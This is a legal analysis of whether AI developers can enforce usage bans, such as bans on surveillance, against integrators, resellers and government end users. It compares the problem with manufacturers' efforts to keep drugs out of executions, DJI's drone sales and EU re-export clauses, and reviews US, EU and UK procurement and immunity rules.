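The law helps more against unauthorised resellers than against an authorised customer that breaks a usage ban. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had allegedly used stolen customer credentials to get into Azure OpenAI and then sold access, along with tools for evading its safeguards. Buyers used the service to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on.

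Microsoft's claims included computer misuse. The group had no right to be in those accounts at all, unlike the police sergeant in *Van Buren*, who had a valid login. Paying a reseller would not by itself give the police in the worked chain a valid login. But if they bought the integrator's product through an authorised reseller, the developer could not argue that they had no right to access it.

### The EU AI Act

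A published ban can have legal effects even if the developer never sues or suspends anyone. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give certain information, including any acceptable use policy, to companies that build the models into AI systems. An integrator in the EU should therefore find it difficult to argue that it wasn't told about a surveillance ban. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

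This duty requires the developer to inform the integrator of any ban on surveillance, but does not require the integrator to tell the police about it. The Act doesn't oblige developers to ban surveillance, and many open-source models are exempt from the duty.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems have more effect further down the chain. They put most duties on the system's provider, normally the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. But responsibility can move to a reseller that puts its own brand on a high-risk system, or to anyone who substantially modifies such a system or changes the purpose of an ordinary one so that it becomes high-risk.

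The last of these could apply to the worked chain. The integrator might sell its product in the EU for estimating crowd sizes and forbid its use on individuals. If the police then used it to profile protest organisers during a criminal investigation, they would probably be changing its purpose to a high-risk one, which would make them the provider. Their duties would include assessing the risks, writing technical documentation and arranging human oversight, which could be very difficult with a product they hadn't built.

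The integrator would normally have to help the police by supplying information and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A field-of-use restriction can therefore protect the integrator from duties that the police would otherwise create for it, and make the forbidden use harder to carry out lawfully.

A ban in the small print may not be enough, because the Act determines a system's intended purpose partly from advertising and sales materials. If the integrator's salespeople show the police how to follow individuals through a crowd, the integrator can't rely on a clause that forbids it.

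When the integrator openly sells a high-risk system, the Act requires the organisation that uses it to take appropriate measures to follow its instructions for use. If those instructions limit police use to suspects in serious crimes, tracking peaceful organisers could break the Act as well as the contract, and a public authority could investigate even if the integrator wanted to keep its customer. The Act thus comes close to binding an end user to the restrictions of a developer it never dealt with, but the integrator would have to include those restrictions in the system's own instructions.

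The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone these high-risk rules for police systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a defence ministry that used a model to select targets would have no duties under it.

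## Have bans on a use worked when other goods went through distributors?

Drug companies have spent about fifteen years trying to keep their products from being used in American executions. They sell mostly through wholesalers, so a prison that buys a drug has usually made no promise to its manufacturer, just as the police agency in the worked chain has made none to the developer. Several companies sued over this, and their cases are the closest test of the developer's claim against the agency. Drone makers and European exporters have also tried to control what happens after a dealer resells their goods.

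### Closing off the supply of execution drugs

By 2011 almost every US state with the death penalty used or planned to use pentobarbital, a sedative sold by the Danish company Lundbeck, in executions. Lundbeck had never sold it directly to prisons. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Company Restricts Access to Drug Used in U.S. Executions*, Lundbeck announced in mid-2011 that it would review every order before shipping and refuse orders from prisons in states that carried out executions. Buyers also had to agree in writing not to redistribute the drug.

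Ohio announced in October 2013 that it did not have enough pentobarbital left for its next execution. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Drug Company Tried to Block the Use of Pentobarbital in Executions* reported that the state then chose an untested combination of two other drugs instead. Missouri turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and so don't need the manufacturer's product.

Governments also tried to keep drugs from being used in executions. Hospira, the only American maker of another execution drug, thiopental, stopped making it in January 2011 after Italy demanded a guarantee that no prison would use supplies from the company's Italian plant for executions. That December, the European Commission restricted exports of both drugs because they were used in capital punishment (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2014).

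Pfizer introduced its own controls in 2016. *Lethal Injection Then and Now* (Lain, 2026) describes it as the last major manufacturer to do so, which closed the only remaining legal route to the big companies' drugs. Even so, Arkansas and Nevada managed to buy them from ordinary wholesalers.

### McKesson and Arkansas

Arkansas planned to execute eight men in eleven days in April 2017, before its supply of a sedative expired. The executions also required vecuronium bromide, which paralyses the muscles. Arkansas had bought Pfizer's version from McKesson, the largest US drug wholesaler. Pfizer said the sale violated its policy, and McKesson said its supplier agreement did not allow use in executions. But Arkansas was not a party to that agreement. A lawyer for the state told the court that McKesson "never asked what Arkansas would do with it", the Portland Press Herald reported.

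McKesson therefore argued mainly that Arkansas had deceived it. According to YubaNet (2017), the company claimed that the state had ordered the drug under a doctor's medical licence, had it shipped to a health facility and promised to return it, then kept both the drug and the refund. A prison official admitted in court that he had deliberately avoided a paper trail, according to FindLaw.

McKesson asked the court to undo the sale because of misrepresentation or mistake (rescission) and to order the return of property wrongly kept (replevin). It also claimed that the state had unjustly enriched itself and had taken private property. Arkansas replied that an order against using the drug would amount to a stay of execution, and that the trial court had no power to grant one (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Arkansas AG*, 2017).

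The courts changed direction several times within a week, according to McKesson's public statements (2017). On 14 April a judge temporarily barred the state from using the drug. McKesson withdrew its request the next day because a federal court had blocked the executions for other reasons. It sued again on 18 April, once the federal block looked uncertain, and a second judge ruled in its favour on the 19th. On the 20th the Arkansas Supreme Court suspended her order, and the state carried out its first execution since 2005 that night. It executed three more men by the end of the month.

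McKesson's lawsuit continued, and the trial judge rejected the state's argument that it could not be sued. But the drug expired before anyone decided who was entitled to it, so the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the case in April 2018 (Womack 2018, *State of Arkansas v. McKesson Medical-Surgical, Inc*). Pfizer had also considered suing, but according to Death Penalty News (2017) it concluded that a lawsuit was very unlikely to get the drug back in time.

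### Alvogen and Nevada

In May 2018 Nevada ordered the sedative midazolam for the execution of Scott Dozier. Its usual wholesaler, Cardinal Health, supplied a version made by Alvogen, which had already written to states objecting to the drug's use in executions and asking them to return any stock.

Nevada did not name the manufacturer until a civil-liberties group won a public-records case days before the execution. Alvogen sued on 10 July. On the morning of 11 July, the day the execution was due, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez barred the state from using Alvogen's drug. She replaced this emergency order with a longer-lasting injunction in September, after a week of hearings.

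The Death Penalty Information Center reports that Gonzalez found "bad faith" and "subterfuge". Nevada's officials knew that Alvogen objected to such sales and had controls to prevent them, so the state was not a good-faith purchaser. Its prison pharmacy director had offered to order more midazolam because she was certain that suppliers would cut her off once the press found out. Gonzalez also accepted that an execution would irreparably harm the manufacturers' reputations. A developer seeking an injunction to stop its model being used for surveillance could argue similar harm.

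Two other manufacturers, Hikma and Sandoz, had joined the case over the other drugs Nevada planned to use. Gonzalez refused them an injunction because there was no evidence that they had sales controls with Cardinal when Nevada bought their products, but she thought Alvogen's contract with Cardinal did forbid the sale. Whether a manufacturer won therefore depended on its contract with the wholesaler, even though Nevada had never signed it.

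The finding about Alvogen's contract is open to question. In its *Petition to Dissolve Stay of Execution Under NRS 176.492* (2018), the Nevada Attorney General's Office pointed out that an Alvogen vice-president had dated the restriction to 28 May, after Nevada had placed its orders on 9 and 10 May and received the last of them on 14 May. The vice-president also alleged an order on 29 May, which might explain the judge's finding, but the state argued that the court record contained no invoice for it.

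Alvogen made a bolder legal argument than McKesson, claiming that it had kept a property interest in the drug because its restrictions on Cardinal followed the drug to later buyers. Nevada relied on the general rule that such restrictions don't bind later buyers. It cited *Garst v. Hall & Lyon* (1901), a Massachusetts case about cut-price medicine with much the same facts and result as *Taddy v Sterious*. *The Availability of Post-Sale Contractual Restrictions in the Wake of Impression Products* (2024) notes that a number of courts have nevertheless allowed sellers to attach restrictions to goods.

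Deception is a better basis for a claim, but it helps the seller more than the manufacturer. Under US sales law, a seller can generally cancel a sale to a buyer who lied to get the goods, although someone who then buys them honestly from that buyer may keep them. Nevada argued that this rule didn't help Alvogen, because Cardinal had acquired the drug honestly and could pass full ownership to anyone. If Nevada deceived anybody, it was Cardinal. In the worked chain, the reseller would similarly have a better claim than the developer if the police had lied about why they wanted the software.

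No higher court decided whether Gonzalez was right. Dozier killed himself in prison in 2019. The Nevada Supreme Court's *Order Dismissing Appeals* (2019) cancelled the injunction that October because the state had no execution scheduled and the midazolam would expire within months. In April 2020, the companies took back their expired drugs, gave refunds and dropped the case, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Battle over drugs for Nevada execution ends with no decision*.

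### Whether the drug bans worked

The lawsuits alone achieved little. The order in Nevada stopped one execution, but the orders in Arkansas failed to stop four. In August 2018 the manufacturer Fresenius Kabi asked for a similar order in Nebraska, and the federal court refused (*Fresenius Kabi USA, LLC v. Nebraska*, D. Neb. 2018). Nebraska executed Carey Dean Moore four days after the hearing. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that a local pharmacy had supplied the state with execution drugs, although the manufacturers' policies prohibited such sales.

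Refusing to supply the drugs has had more effect. After the settlement, Nevada's attorney general acknowledged that the state had no drugs for an execution. Lain argues that shortages, along with botched executions and lawsuits, have made the death penalty much harder to carry out. But some states have found substitutes. Alabama carried out the world's first execution by nitrogen gas in 2024, and several states were still using pentobarbital in October 2026, according to ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026).

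States also conceal where they get their execution drugs, and a manufacturer cannot cut off a supplier without knowing who it is. ABC News' *State seeks to block Christa Pike's attorneys from inspecting execution drug* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Tennessee tried to stop a prisoner's lawyers from examining the pentobarbital from her failed execution, arguing that this would reveal the supplier.

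### DJI's drones in Ukraine

DJI, a Chinese company, is the world's largest maker of civilian drones. In a statement that DroneDJ (2022) reproduced in April 2022, DJI said that it did not sell or adapt drones for military use, or repair drones it knew were in military use. It said that its distributors and resellers had agreed not to sell to customers who clearly planned to use the drones for military purposes, and that it would stop dealing with any distributor or reseller that broke this commitment.

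On 26 April, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, DJI suspended sales in both countries. Both armies were reportedly using its drones, which can help find targets and direct artillery, and can be adapted to drop grenades. DJI had asked dealers not to sell drones for combat, but its spokesman, Adam Lisberg, acknowledged that the drones had reached the war anyway, according to The Verge Today's *Dji halt drone shipments russia ukraine war*. He didn't expect the suspension to be foolproof either.

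DJI's restrictions did not keep its drones out of the war in Ukraine. Soldiers, volunteers and dealers bought them in other countries, and both armies kept using them in large numbers. DJI's dealers had promised only to refuse buyers whose military purpose was clear, so a shop in Poland or Kazakhstan could sell to a customer who didn't mention the war without breaking that promise.

DJI also had trouble confirming breaches. PetaPixel's *DJI Halts Sales of its Drones to Both Russia and Ukraine* (2022) cited a Reuters report that DJI knew of footage suggesting Russian military use but had been unable to verify it. A serial number can identify a drone, but it doesn't show whether the drone is being used for rescue work or for military targeting.

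DJI did have one technical control, software that prevents its drones from flying in chosen areas. In March 2022 it offered to block flights throughout Ukraine if the government formally asked, but warned that this would affect all DJI drones there, including Ukraine's own. Similarly, a developer that suspends an integrator's whole account also cuts off customers who have followed the restrictions.

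### The EU's ban on re-export to Russia

EU law now requires some exporters to impose a restriction of this kind. Since 20 March 2024, Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014 has required them to put a ban on re-export to Russia into new sales contracts, according to Fieldfisher's *No re-export to Russia clause*. The rule covers aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and a list of "common high priority items", such as chips, that Russia needs for its weapons. Sales to certain partner countries, such as the United States and Japan, are exempt.

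If a Dutch company wants to sell chips to a wholesaler in Turkey, the European Commission (2024) advises it not to do so if the wholesaler refuses a clause banning re-export to Russia. The exporter must also be able to prove to the authorities that the clause is in place (Clifford Chance, *Guidance Published on No Re-Export to Russia Clauses*, 2024) and must report any breach it discovers.

The contract has to include "adequate remedies". Mondaq's *EU Sanctions Ensuring Compliance with the New No Re-Export to Russia Clause* quotes the Commission's guidance that these should be "reasonably strong" and aim to deter breaches, for example by ending the contract or charging a penalty. The Commission's model clause, reproduced in the National Law Review, also requires the buyer to use its best efforts to stop resellers further down the chain from frustrating the ban, and to set up a system to detect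 any that do. Exporters may use other wording, and the law firm Baker Tilly has questioned whether the model clause is legally sound.

With an agreed penalty, the exporter doesn't have to prove its loss, but it can claim the penalty only from its own customer. If the Turkish wholesaler sells to a trader in Kyrgyzstan who sends the chips to Russia, the exporter has no contract with the trader, and the wholesaler may be able to show that it did its best. Contracts with public authorities outside the EU are exempt, as Thomson Reuters notes, so a rule modelled on this one would miss many of the government buyers that worry AI developers.

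Article 12ga, added later, is closer to an AI licence. Since December 2024, it has required companies that license intellectual property or trade secrets related to the high-priority items to forbid the use of what they license for goods destined for Russia. The companies must also include a flow-down clause that makes licensees impose the same ban on sublicensees.

Nobody seems to have measured whether Article 12g has reduced shipments to Russia. Doing so would be difficult because the EU introduced other sanctions at about the same time and smuggled sales go unreported. The rule has changed what sellers must do, but a drop in the number of chips found in Russian missiles would be stronger evidence that it works.

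### Which advantages an AI developer has

Drug manufacturers did better than DJI largely because they sold through fewer distributors and could cut off new supplies until a prison's stock ran out. AI developers have some of these advantages with hosted models, but very few once the weights have been copied.

| | Execution drugs | DJI drones | Hosted model | Copied weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
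| Few distributors? | Three wholesalers handle most US sales, but pharmacies resell | No, shops sell them worldwide | Few hosts, but many integrators | No, anyone with a copy can share it |
| Traceable units? | Labels and invoices, if the state discloses them | Serial numbers | Account records | Sometimes, if the model has a fingerprint |
| Can the maker refuse further supply? | Yes, and old stock expires | Yes, but existing drones keep flying | Yes, from the next prompt | Only new versions |
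| Public law behind the ban? | European export controls | Chinese export controls on some drones since 2023 | Depends on the country and the use | Depends on the country and the use |

The power to refuse supply matters most. Alvogen had to sue to stop Nevada from using vials of its drug that the state already held. An agency using a hosted model needs the host's servers each time it sends a prompt, so a developer or cloud company can suspend the account without going to court. The agency would then have to sue if it thought the suspension broke the contract.

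With copied weights, the developer is worse off than Alvogen was. Weights do not expire, and the agency can make as many backups as it likes. Even if a court ordered the agency to return or delete its copy, the developer would struggle to check that it had complied. The agency might eventually want a newer model, but until then refusing to supply one would have no effect.

Refusing to supply a buyer also works better when other suppliers refuse too. Ohio could not easily find another source of pentobarbital, and the drug it chose next became harder to get as more manufacturers introduced controls. A police force that loses access to one hosted model, however, can often switch to another.

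A law like Article 12g could require hosts and integrators to include a surveillance ban in their contracts, and fine those that left it out. Regulators could enforce this fairly easily against large cloud companies, which are few and keep records, but would find it much harder to reach everyone who shares a copy of the weights. The US government's January 2025 rule on exporting AI models would have required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government announced that May that it was withdrawing the rule.

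## What changes when the end user is a government?

Governments are the main buyers of weapons and large-scale surveillance, so developers' bans on these uses mostly restrict governments. Unlike most customers, a government can write its own purchasing rules, keep its use of a model secret and limit what a court may order it to do. The police agency in the worked chain could be county, state or federal, and the developer's rights depend a good deal on which.

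### Buying on the vendor's usual licence

US agencies have long bought commercial software on much the same terms as everyone else. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, traditionally required agencies to accept the licence a vendor customarily gives the public, as long as it was consistent with federal law and met the government's needs. The Defense Department's supplement, the DFARS, has similarly given the department only the rights in that licence.

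The US government began rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in 2025, and the General Services Administration's (GSA's) new text on commercial purchases took effect that November. Government contracts still seem to include vendors' standard licences. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (March 2026) notes that these licences are typically part of contracts on the GSA Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers from which agencies order.

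If a developer's standard licence bans surveillance, the ban starts out as part of a government agency's deal, just as it would for a private company. An agency that wants to track people can say the licence doesn't meet its needs, but it then has to negotiate a different licence or buy a different model.

Some standard terms can't be enforced against a federal agency. An agency generally can't promise an open-ended indemnity, because federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided. GSA's usual terms for commercial purchases stop a vendor from materially changing its licence without the government's written agreement. A federal agency could therefore ignore a surveillance ban that the developer added after the sale, unless its contracting officer had accepted it.

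Clicking "I agree" at a login screen is also less likely to bind a federal agency than a private customer, because only an official with contracting authority can bind the agency, and the employee who clicks usually has none. The developer therefore needs to get its policy into the contract that the contracting officer signs.

A vendor may not be able to suspend service to an agency that breaks the usage policy. GSA's usual terms have required a vendor to keep supplying the software while it pursues a claim, unless the contract allows suspension. That probably explains why OpenAI's agreement for government buyers lets the company suspend service only in a security emergency or where the law requires it.

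Defence contracts under the FAR contain a similar duty. The clause, which Trope quotes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" with its work until a dispute is resolved. Trope notes that commercial contracts seldom contain such a clause. His example is Project Maven, for which Google built software to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked Google to cancel the project. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel, and stopping work would have damaged the performance record that agencies check before they award contracts. Google continued the work and then didn't seek a follow-on contract.

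The Defense Department also buys new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which are mostly outside the FAR, so a developer may be able to negotiate a right to stop. When a model reaches the department through an integrator, the integrator has the duty to continue because it signed the contract. If the developer cuts off the model to enforce its surveillance ban, the integrator can't continue and could be in breach of a federal contract.

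### Avue and the reseller's contract

Avue Technologies sells human-resources software. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bought licences for it through Carahsoft, the reseller that now supplies Claude to federal agencies. According to Fenwick's *The Power of Procurement Contracts*, Avue claims that FDA employees downloaded its software in breach of the licence.

The FDA had ordered under Carahsoft's Schedule contract with GSA, not under a contract with Avue. But the Schedule contract included Avue's licence, a practice that National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Opens the Door for Software Companies Selling Through Resellers* (2024) describes as standard. Avue argued that this gave it a contract with the government that it could enforce itself.

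The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between civilian agencies and their contractors, dismissed the case in January 2022. The board can decide only claims under "procurement contracts". As LexBlog explains, it held that Avue's licence wasn't one, because the licence didn't oblige Avue to supply anything or the government to pay Avue.

The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit set that decision aside in *Avue Technologies Corporation v. HHS* (2024). Avue had plausibly alleged that the incorporated licence made it party to a procurement contract, and Crowell & Moring's *Just Trust Me on This* (2024) summarises the ruling as holding that such an allegation is enough to get a hearing. The court left it to the board to decide whether Avue actually had a contract.

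Avue lost again when the case went back to the board. Whitcomb Law's *Avue v. HHS* reports that the board dismissed the claims against both the FDA and GSA, holding that it had no jurisdiction and that, even if it did, Avue had no enforceable right.

This is discouraging for AI developers, because Avue had done much of what a careful developer would do. Its licence was addressed to the agency that used the software, and the government had accepted it as part of a signed contract. In the worked chain, the developer's ban might appear only in its contract with the integrator, which would put the developer in a considerably weaker position than Avue. Anthropic's terms for agencies that buy through Carahsoft describe an agreement between Anthropic and the agency, but after *Avue* that may not be enough for Anthropic to bring a claim before the board.

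The developer could ask the reseller to bring the claim instead. Federal contractors sometimes sponsor a supplier's claim, although they can generally recover the supplier's loss only if they have reimbursed the supplier or are liable to do so. A reseller that sells hundreds of other products to the same agencies has little reason to sue one of them over a usage policy.

Selling directly to the agency would avoid the problem, but the developer would still struggle to stop the surveillance. The boards and the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most money claims against the United States, generally can't order an agency to keep a promise. They can award damages, but those would again be close to zero.

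### Why a court can't order a federal agency to stop

If the agency made an unauthorised copy of the weights, the developer could try an infringement claim, which doesn't require a contract. This assumes that some copyright or patent protects the model. Even then, a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, rules out an injunction against the federal government and limits the developer to suing for money in the Court of Federal Claims.

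The statute also protects companies that infringe for the government with its authorisation or consent. Congress extended the patent rule to contractors in 1918, after the Navy reported that manufacturers were reluctant to take war work because patent owners might sue them. If an integrator installs unlicensed copies of a model on a federal agency's instructions, the developer may be unable to stop the integrator either. Federal contracts often include advance consent to patent infringement. Copyright has no equally standard consent, so an integrator accused of copying would have to show that the government agreed to it in some other way.

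A developer also can't sue a federal agency under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's rules on digital locks or deleted licence notices. The Federal Circuit held in *Blueport v. United States* (2008) that the government has not agreed to be sued under the Act.

Section 1498 doesn't cover state and local police. A county force can be sued for copyright infringement like any ordinary defendant, as the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department was over its extra software installations. States, however, have constitutional immunity from most claims for damages. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), a videographer accused North Carolina of using his footage without permission, and the Supreme Court held that Congress had not validly removed that immunity for copyright claims. A federal court can still order state officials to stop a continuing infringement.

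| If the infringer is | Can the developer recover money? | Can a court order an end to the infringement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| County or city police | Yes | Yes, if the developer proves irreparable harm |
| State police | Generally not | Yes, by an order against the responsible officials |
| Federal agency | Yes, from the United States | No |

A developer would therefore find its restrictions easiest to enforce against a local police force and hardest to enforce against the federal agencies that buy weapons and run the largest surveillance programmes.

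### The Navy's 429,000 copies

Bitmanagement, a small German company, makes BS Contact Geo, which displays three-dimensional models of places. It sold the program to the US Navy through a reseller, Planet 9 Studios. The Navy bought 119 licences, each for one computer, according to WilmerHale, the law firm that represented Bitmanagement.

The Navy then wanted to make the program available across its whole network. Bitmanagement cooperated with a plan that let the Navy install it widely but required a tracking program, Flexera, to limit how many people ran it at once, an arrangement called a floating licence. The Navy went on to install the program on more than 429,000 computers. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. US*, Flexera failed to limit the program's use.

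Bitmanagement sued for copyright infringement in 2016. No written contract settled whether the Navy could make the copies, so the courts had to infer the terms from how the two sides had behaved. In 2019 the trial court found no infringement because Bitmanagement had given the Navy an implied licence to install the program across the network. In 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed that there was an implied licence but held that it depended on the Navy using Flexera to limit the number of users. The Navy had not done so, and therefore had no permission for the copies.

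This part of the case helps developers. A company that sold through a reseller enforced a condition against the US military even though the condition appeared in no signed licence. A developer might make a similar argument if it let an agency install its weights widely only because the agency promised to log every use, and the agency then switched the logs off. But the Navy had made hundreds of thousands of copies. An agency that uses one properly licensed copy of a model to track people has probably not infringed copyright, for the same reason that Glider's users hadn't.

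The damages were much less encouraging. Bitmanagement wanted nearly $86 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bitmanagement Loses Bid to Boost Software Copyright Recovery* (2025), or about $200 per installation. The Federal Circuit had already ruled out a per-copy award. IP Update quotes its instruction that damages should reflect the Navy's "actual usage" beyond what the implied licence allowed. The trial court considered what the two sides would have agreed if they had negotiated a proper licence in advance, and arrived at $154,400, or about 36 cents per computer. The Federal Circuit upheld that figure in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. US* (2025).

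The Bitmanagement litigation took more than eight years and two rounds of appeals (Wilson, 2025, *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*). One lesson Wilson draws is that software companies should make sure they can enforce the terms they negotiate with the government.

Basing damages on an imagined negotiation assumes that the two sides would have reached a deal. That suits a company that wanted to be paid more, as Bitmanagement did, but not a developer that would have refused to license surveillance at any price. Suppose a federal agency pays $300,000 a year to run one copy of a model for translating documents, then makes two more copies to track protest organisers. If the developer proves infringement, the court might award it roughly the price of two more licences. Under Section 1498, the agency could in effect pay that amount and keep tracking people despite the developer's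 ban.

### When the use is secret

All of these claims require the developer to find out what the agency did. Bitmanagement could count installations, but a developer whose model runs on a classified network may have no information about its use. An agency can also refuse a public-records request for classified documents.

If a leak reveals the surveillance, the developer still has to prove it. The government can invoke the state-secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when disclosing it would endanger national security. In 1991 the Navy cancelled McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics' contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft because the companies were behind schedule. They replied that the government had withheld what it already knew about stealth technology. The Navy wanted $1.35 billion back, and the companies wanted about $1.2 billion more.

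In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), no court could examine the companies' argument without revealing military secrets, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been when the lawsuit began, and neither could collect. That was a reasonable compromise between two parties that each wanted money. But a developer seeking to stop a secret use of its model would lose entirely under the same approach, because the use would continue.

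Suing the integrator might not help. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it planned the flights on which the CIA took them abroad to be interrogated and tortured. The government intervened and invoked the state secrets privilege, and in 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case by six votes to five, although the defendant was a private company. A developer that sued an integrator over a classified surveillance system could expect the government to intervene and invoke the privilege too.

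### "Any lawful use"

In 2026 the government moved from defending itself against vendors' restrictions to trying to keep them out of its contracts. In a memorandum on AI strategy dated 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to add "any lawful use" language to the department's AI services contracts within 180 days, and to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

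Under such a term, only the law limits use, and the law can be much looser than a developer's policy. No US statute generally bans autonomous weapons. A Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can change its own directive. Federal agencies have also bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The Privacy Act restricts the records an agency may keep about how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as by going to a protest, but it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. A federal agency could therefore have a decent legal argument for tracking the organisers in the worked chain without their consent, which Anthropic's policy would forbid.

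The case for the department's position is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army uses its equipment. Commanders also don't want to discover during an operation that a supplier's policy forbids what they are doing. The case against it is that the law doesn't yet account for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency that buys millions of location records can now learn a lot from them without the many analysts it needed until recently.

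The memorandum instructs officials. It doesn't itself change contracts that companies have already signed or release an integrator from its promises to a developer. An integrator that promises a developer to prevent surveillance, then promises the department any lawful use, is bound by both promises but can't keep both. A sensible integrator would ask the developer for an exception before signing with the department. The developer can refuse, as Anthropic did before the department removed it from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the D.C. Circuit backed the removal.

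### GSA's clause for civilian agencies

On 6 March 2026 GSA proposed similar terms for companies that sell through its Schedule. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system would not have been allowed to refuse a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of a "Service Provider", meaning any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the system without being party to the contract. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by a Service Provider.

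The draft didn't require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. Baker Botts read it as aimed at filters, system prompts and restrictions on use, so a model trained to refuse certain requests could presumably have kept refusing them. The draft also let an agency and a contractor agree on different licence terms for a particular order, which a developer with enough bargaining power might have used to restore its surveillance ban.

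GSA wanted to override the policies of a developer with which it had no contract, which was the developer's privity problem in reverse. Its solution was to make the contractor responsible for the developer's compliance. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its model by clicking to accept a developer's standard terms. The company would have been responsible for the compliance of a developer that had no reason to change those terms for it.

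The clause's claim to prevail over a developer's policy doesn't bind the developer, for the same reasons that a developer can't bind someone it has no contract with. The developer's licence to the contractor excluded surveillance, so the contractor couldn't give the government the right to use the model for it. The government could have claimed against the contractor for promising that right, but the developer could still have ended the contractor's access.

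GSA postponed the draft after industry objected, and published a heavily revised version on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that the revision removed both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. Under the new version, the government would get only the commercially available features it needed for the work described in the contract.

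The June draft assigned duties to four roles in the supply chain. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists them as the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it and the service provider that delivers the finished product. The main contractor would have had to pass a separate set of terms down to each. These flow-down clauses contained the government's requirements on matters such as data and bias, not a developer's restrictions on use.

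Many contractors said they couldn't do this. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that most of them are integrators or users of somebody else's model and lack the technical access and bargaining power to make a developer comply. The Coalition asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when a developer refused to change its standard terms.

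GSA released the final text of its AI contract clause at the end of September as a "class deviation" from its regulations. According to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause is policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation, which would require another round of public comment. It took effect on 19 October for new contracts, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA planned to include it in an update to its Schedule contracts on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

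The clause now covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including click-wrap, but neither Wiley's summary nor Will's mentions any return of the "any lawful" licence or the ban on refusals. By itself, a surveillance ban in a developer's policy therefore doesn't seem to conflict with the clause, though it could conflict with a particular contract if the agency has ordered work that includes surveillance.

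The developer's ability to check on the agency is less certain. Companies that provide hosting, support or security may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, and reading an agency's prompts to look for policy violations is arguably not necessary. The clause also defines "government usage context", which covers records created by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. A log showing that an agency had asked for 400 people's movements would fit that definition well. A developer can still ask the agency how it uses the model, as Anthropic's terms allow, but may be unable to verify the answer.

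The flow-down duties are narrower than in June. Contractors need to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data, and they must use "best efforts" to vet them. Wiley adds that a contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. The government may suspend its use of a model whenever it chooses.

Officials may still be able to pressure developers. The government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as saying that this "could mean very different things to different people". An official might regard a model's refusal to profile protesters as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause left officials some room to coerce a vendor, though much less than the earlier drafts did.

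Congress doesn't seem to have passed a law on whether vendors may restrict lawful government uses. That leaves the matter to purchasing rules, which an administration can change far more easily than a statute. GSA changed its position between March and June.

### Crown use and European tenders

The United States isn't unusual in limiting what rights owners can do against a government. TRIPS, the main international agreement on intellectual property, lets countries restrict the remedy for government use to payment.

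Under Britain's Patents Act 1977, a government department, or a company it authorises in writing, may use a patented invention "for the services of the Crown" without the owner's consent, in return for compensation. The Act goes further than § 1498 by also cancelling terms in the owner's agreements with other companies as far as they would restrict that use. If a developer licensed a patented method to an integrator for any purpose except surveillance, and a department authorised the integrator to use it for surveillance, the restriction would not apply to that work.

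The Crown has no equally general right to use copyright works, but in ordinary civil cases the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 prevents English courts from granting injunctions against it. The courts can instead declare that a department is infringing, and departments normally comply. Local police forces generally aren't part of the Crown, so a developer could at least ask for an injunction against one, as it could against a county force in the US.

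British public bodies also tend to buy on the government's terms. Under G-Cloud, the main framework for buying cloud services, a supplier's own terms can form part of the contract but rank below the government's. A usage policy can therefore apply to a British agency except where it conflicts with a higher-ranking term.

Rules on government use of patents and copyright vary among EU countries. EU law allows them to make an exception to copyright for public security, but this exception is in the general copyright directive, not the one on computer programs. If courts decide that model weights aren't a program, police in a country that has adopted the exception might be able to rely on it to copy the weights.

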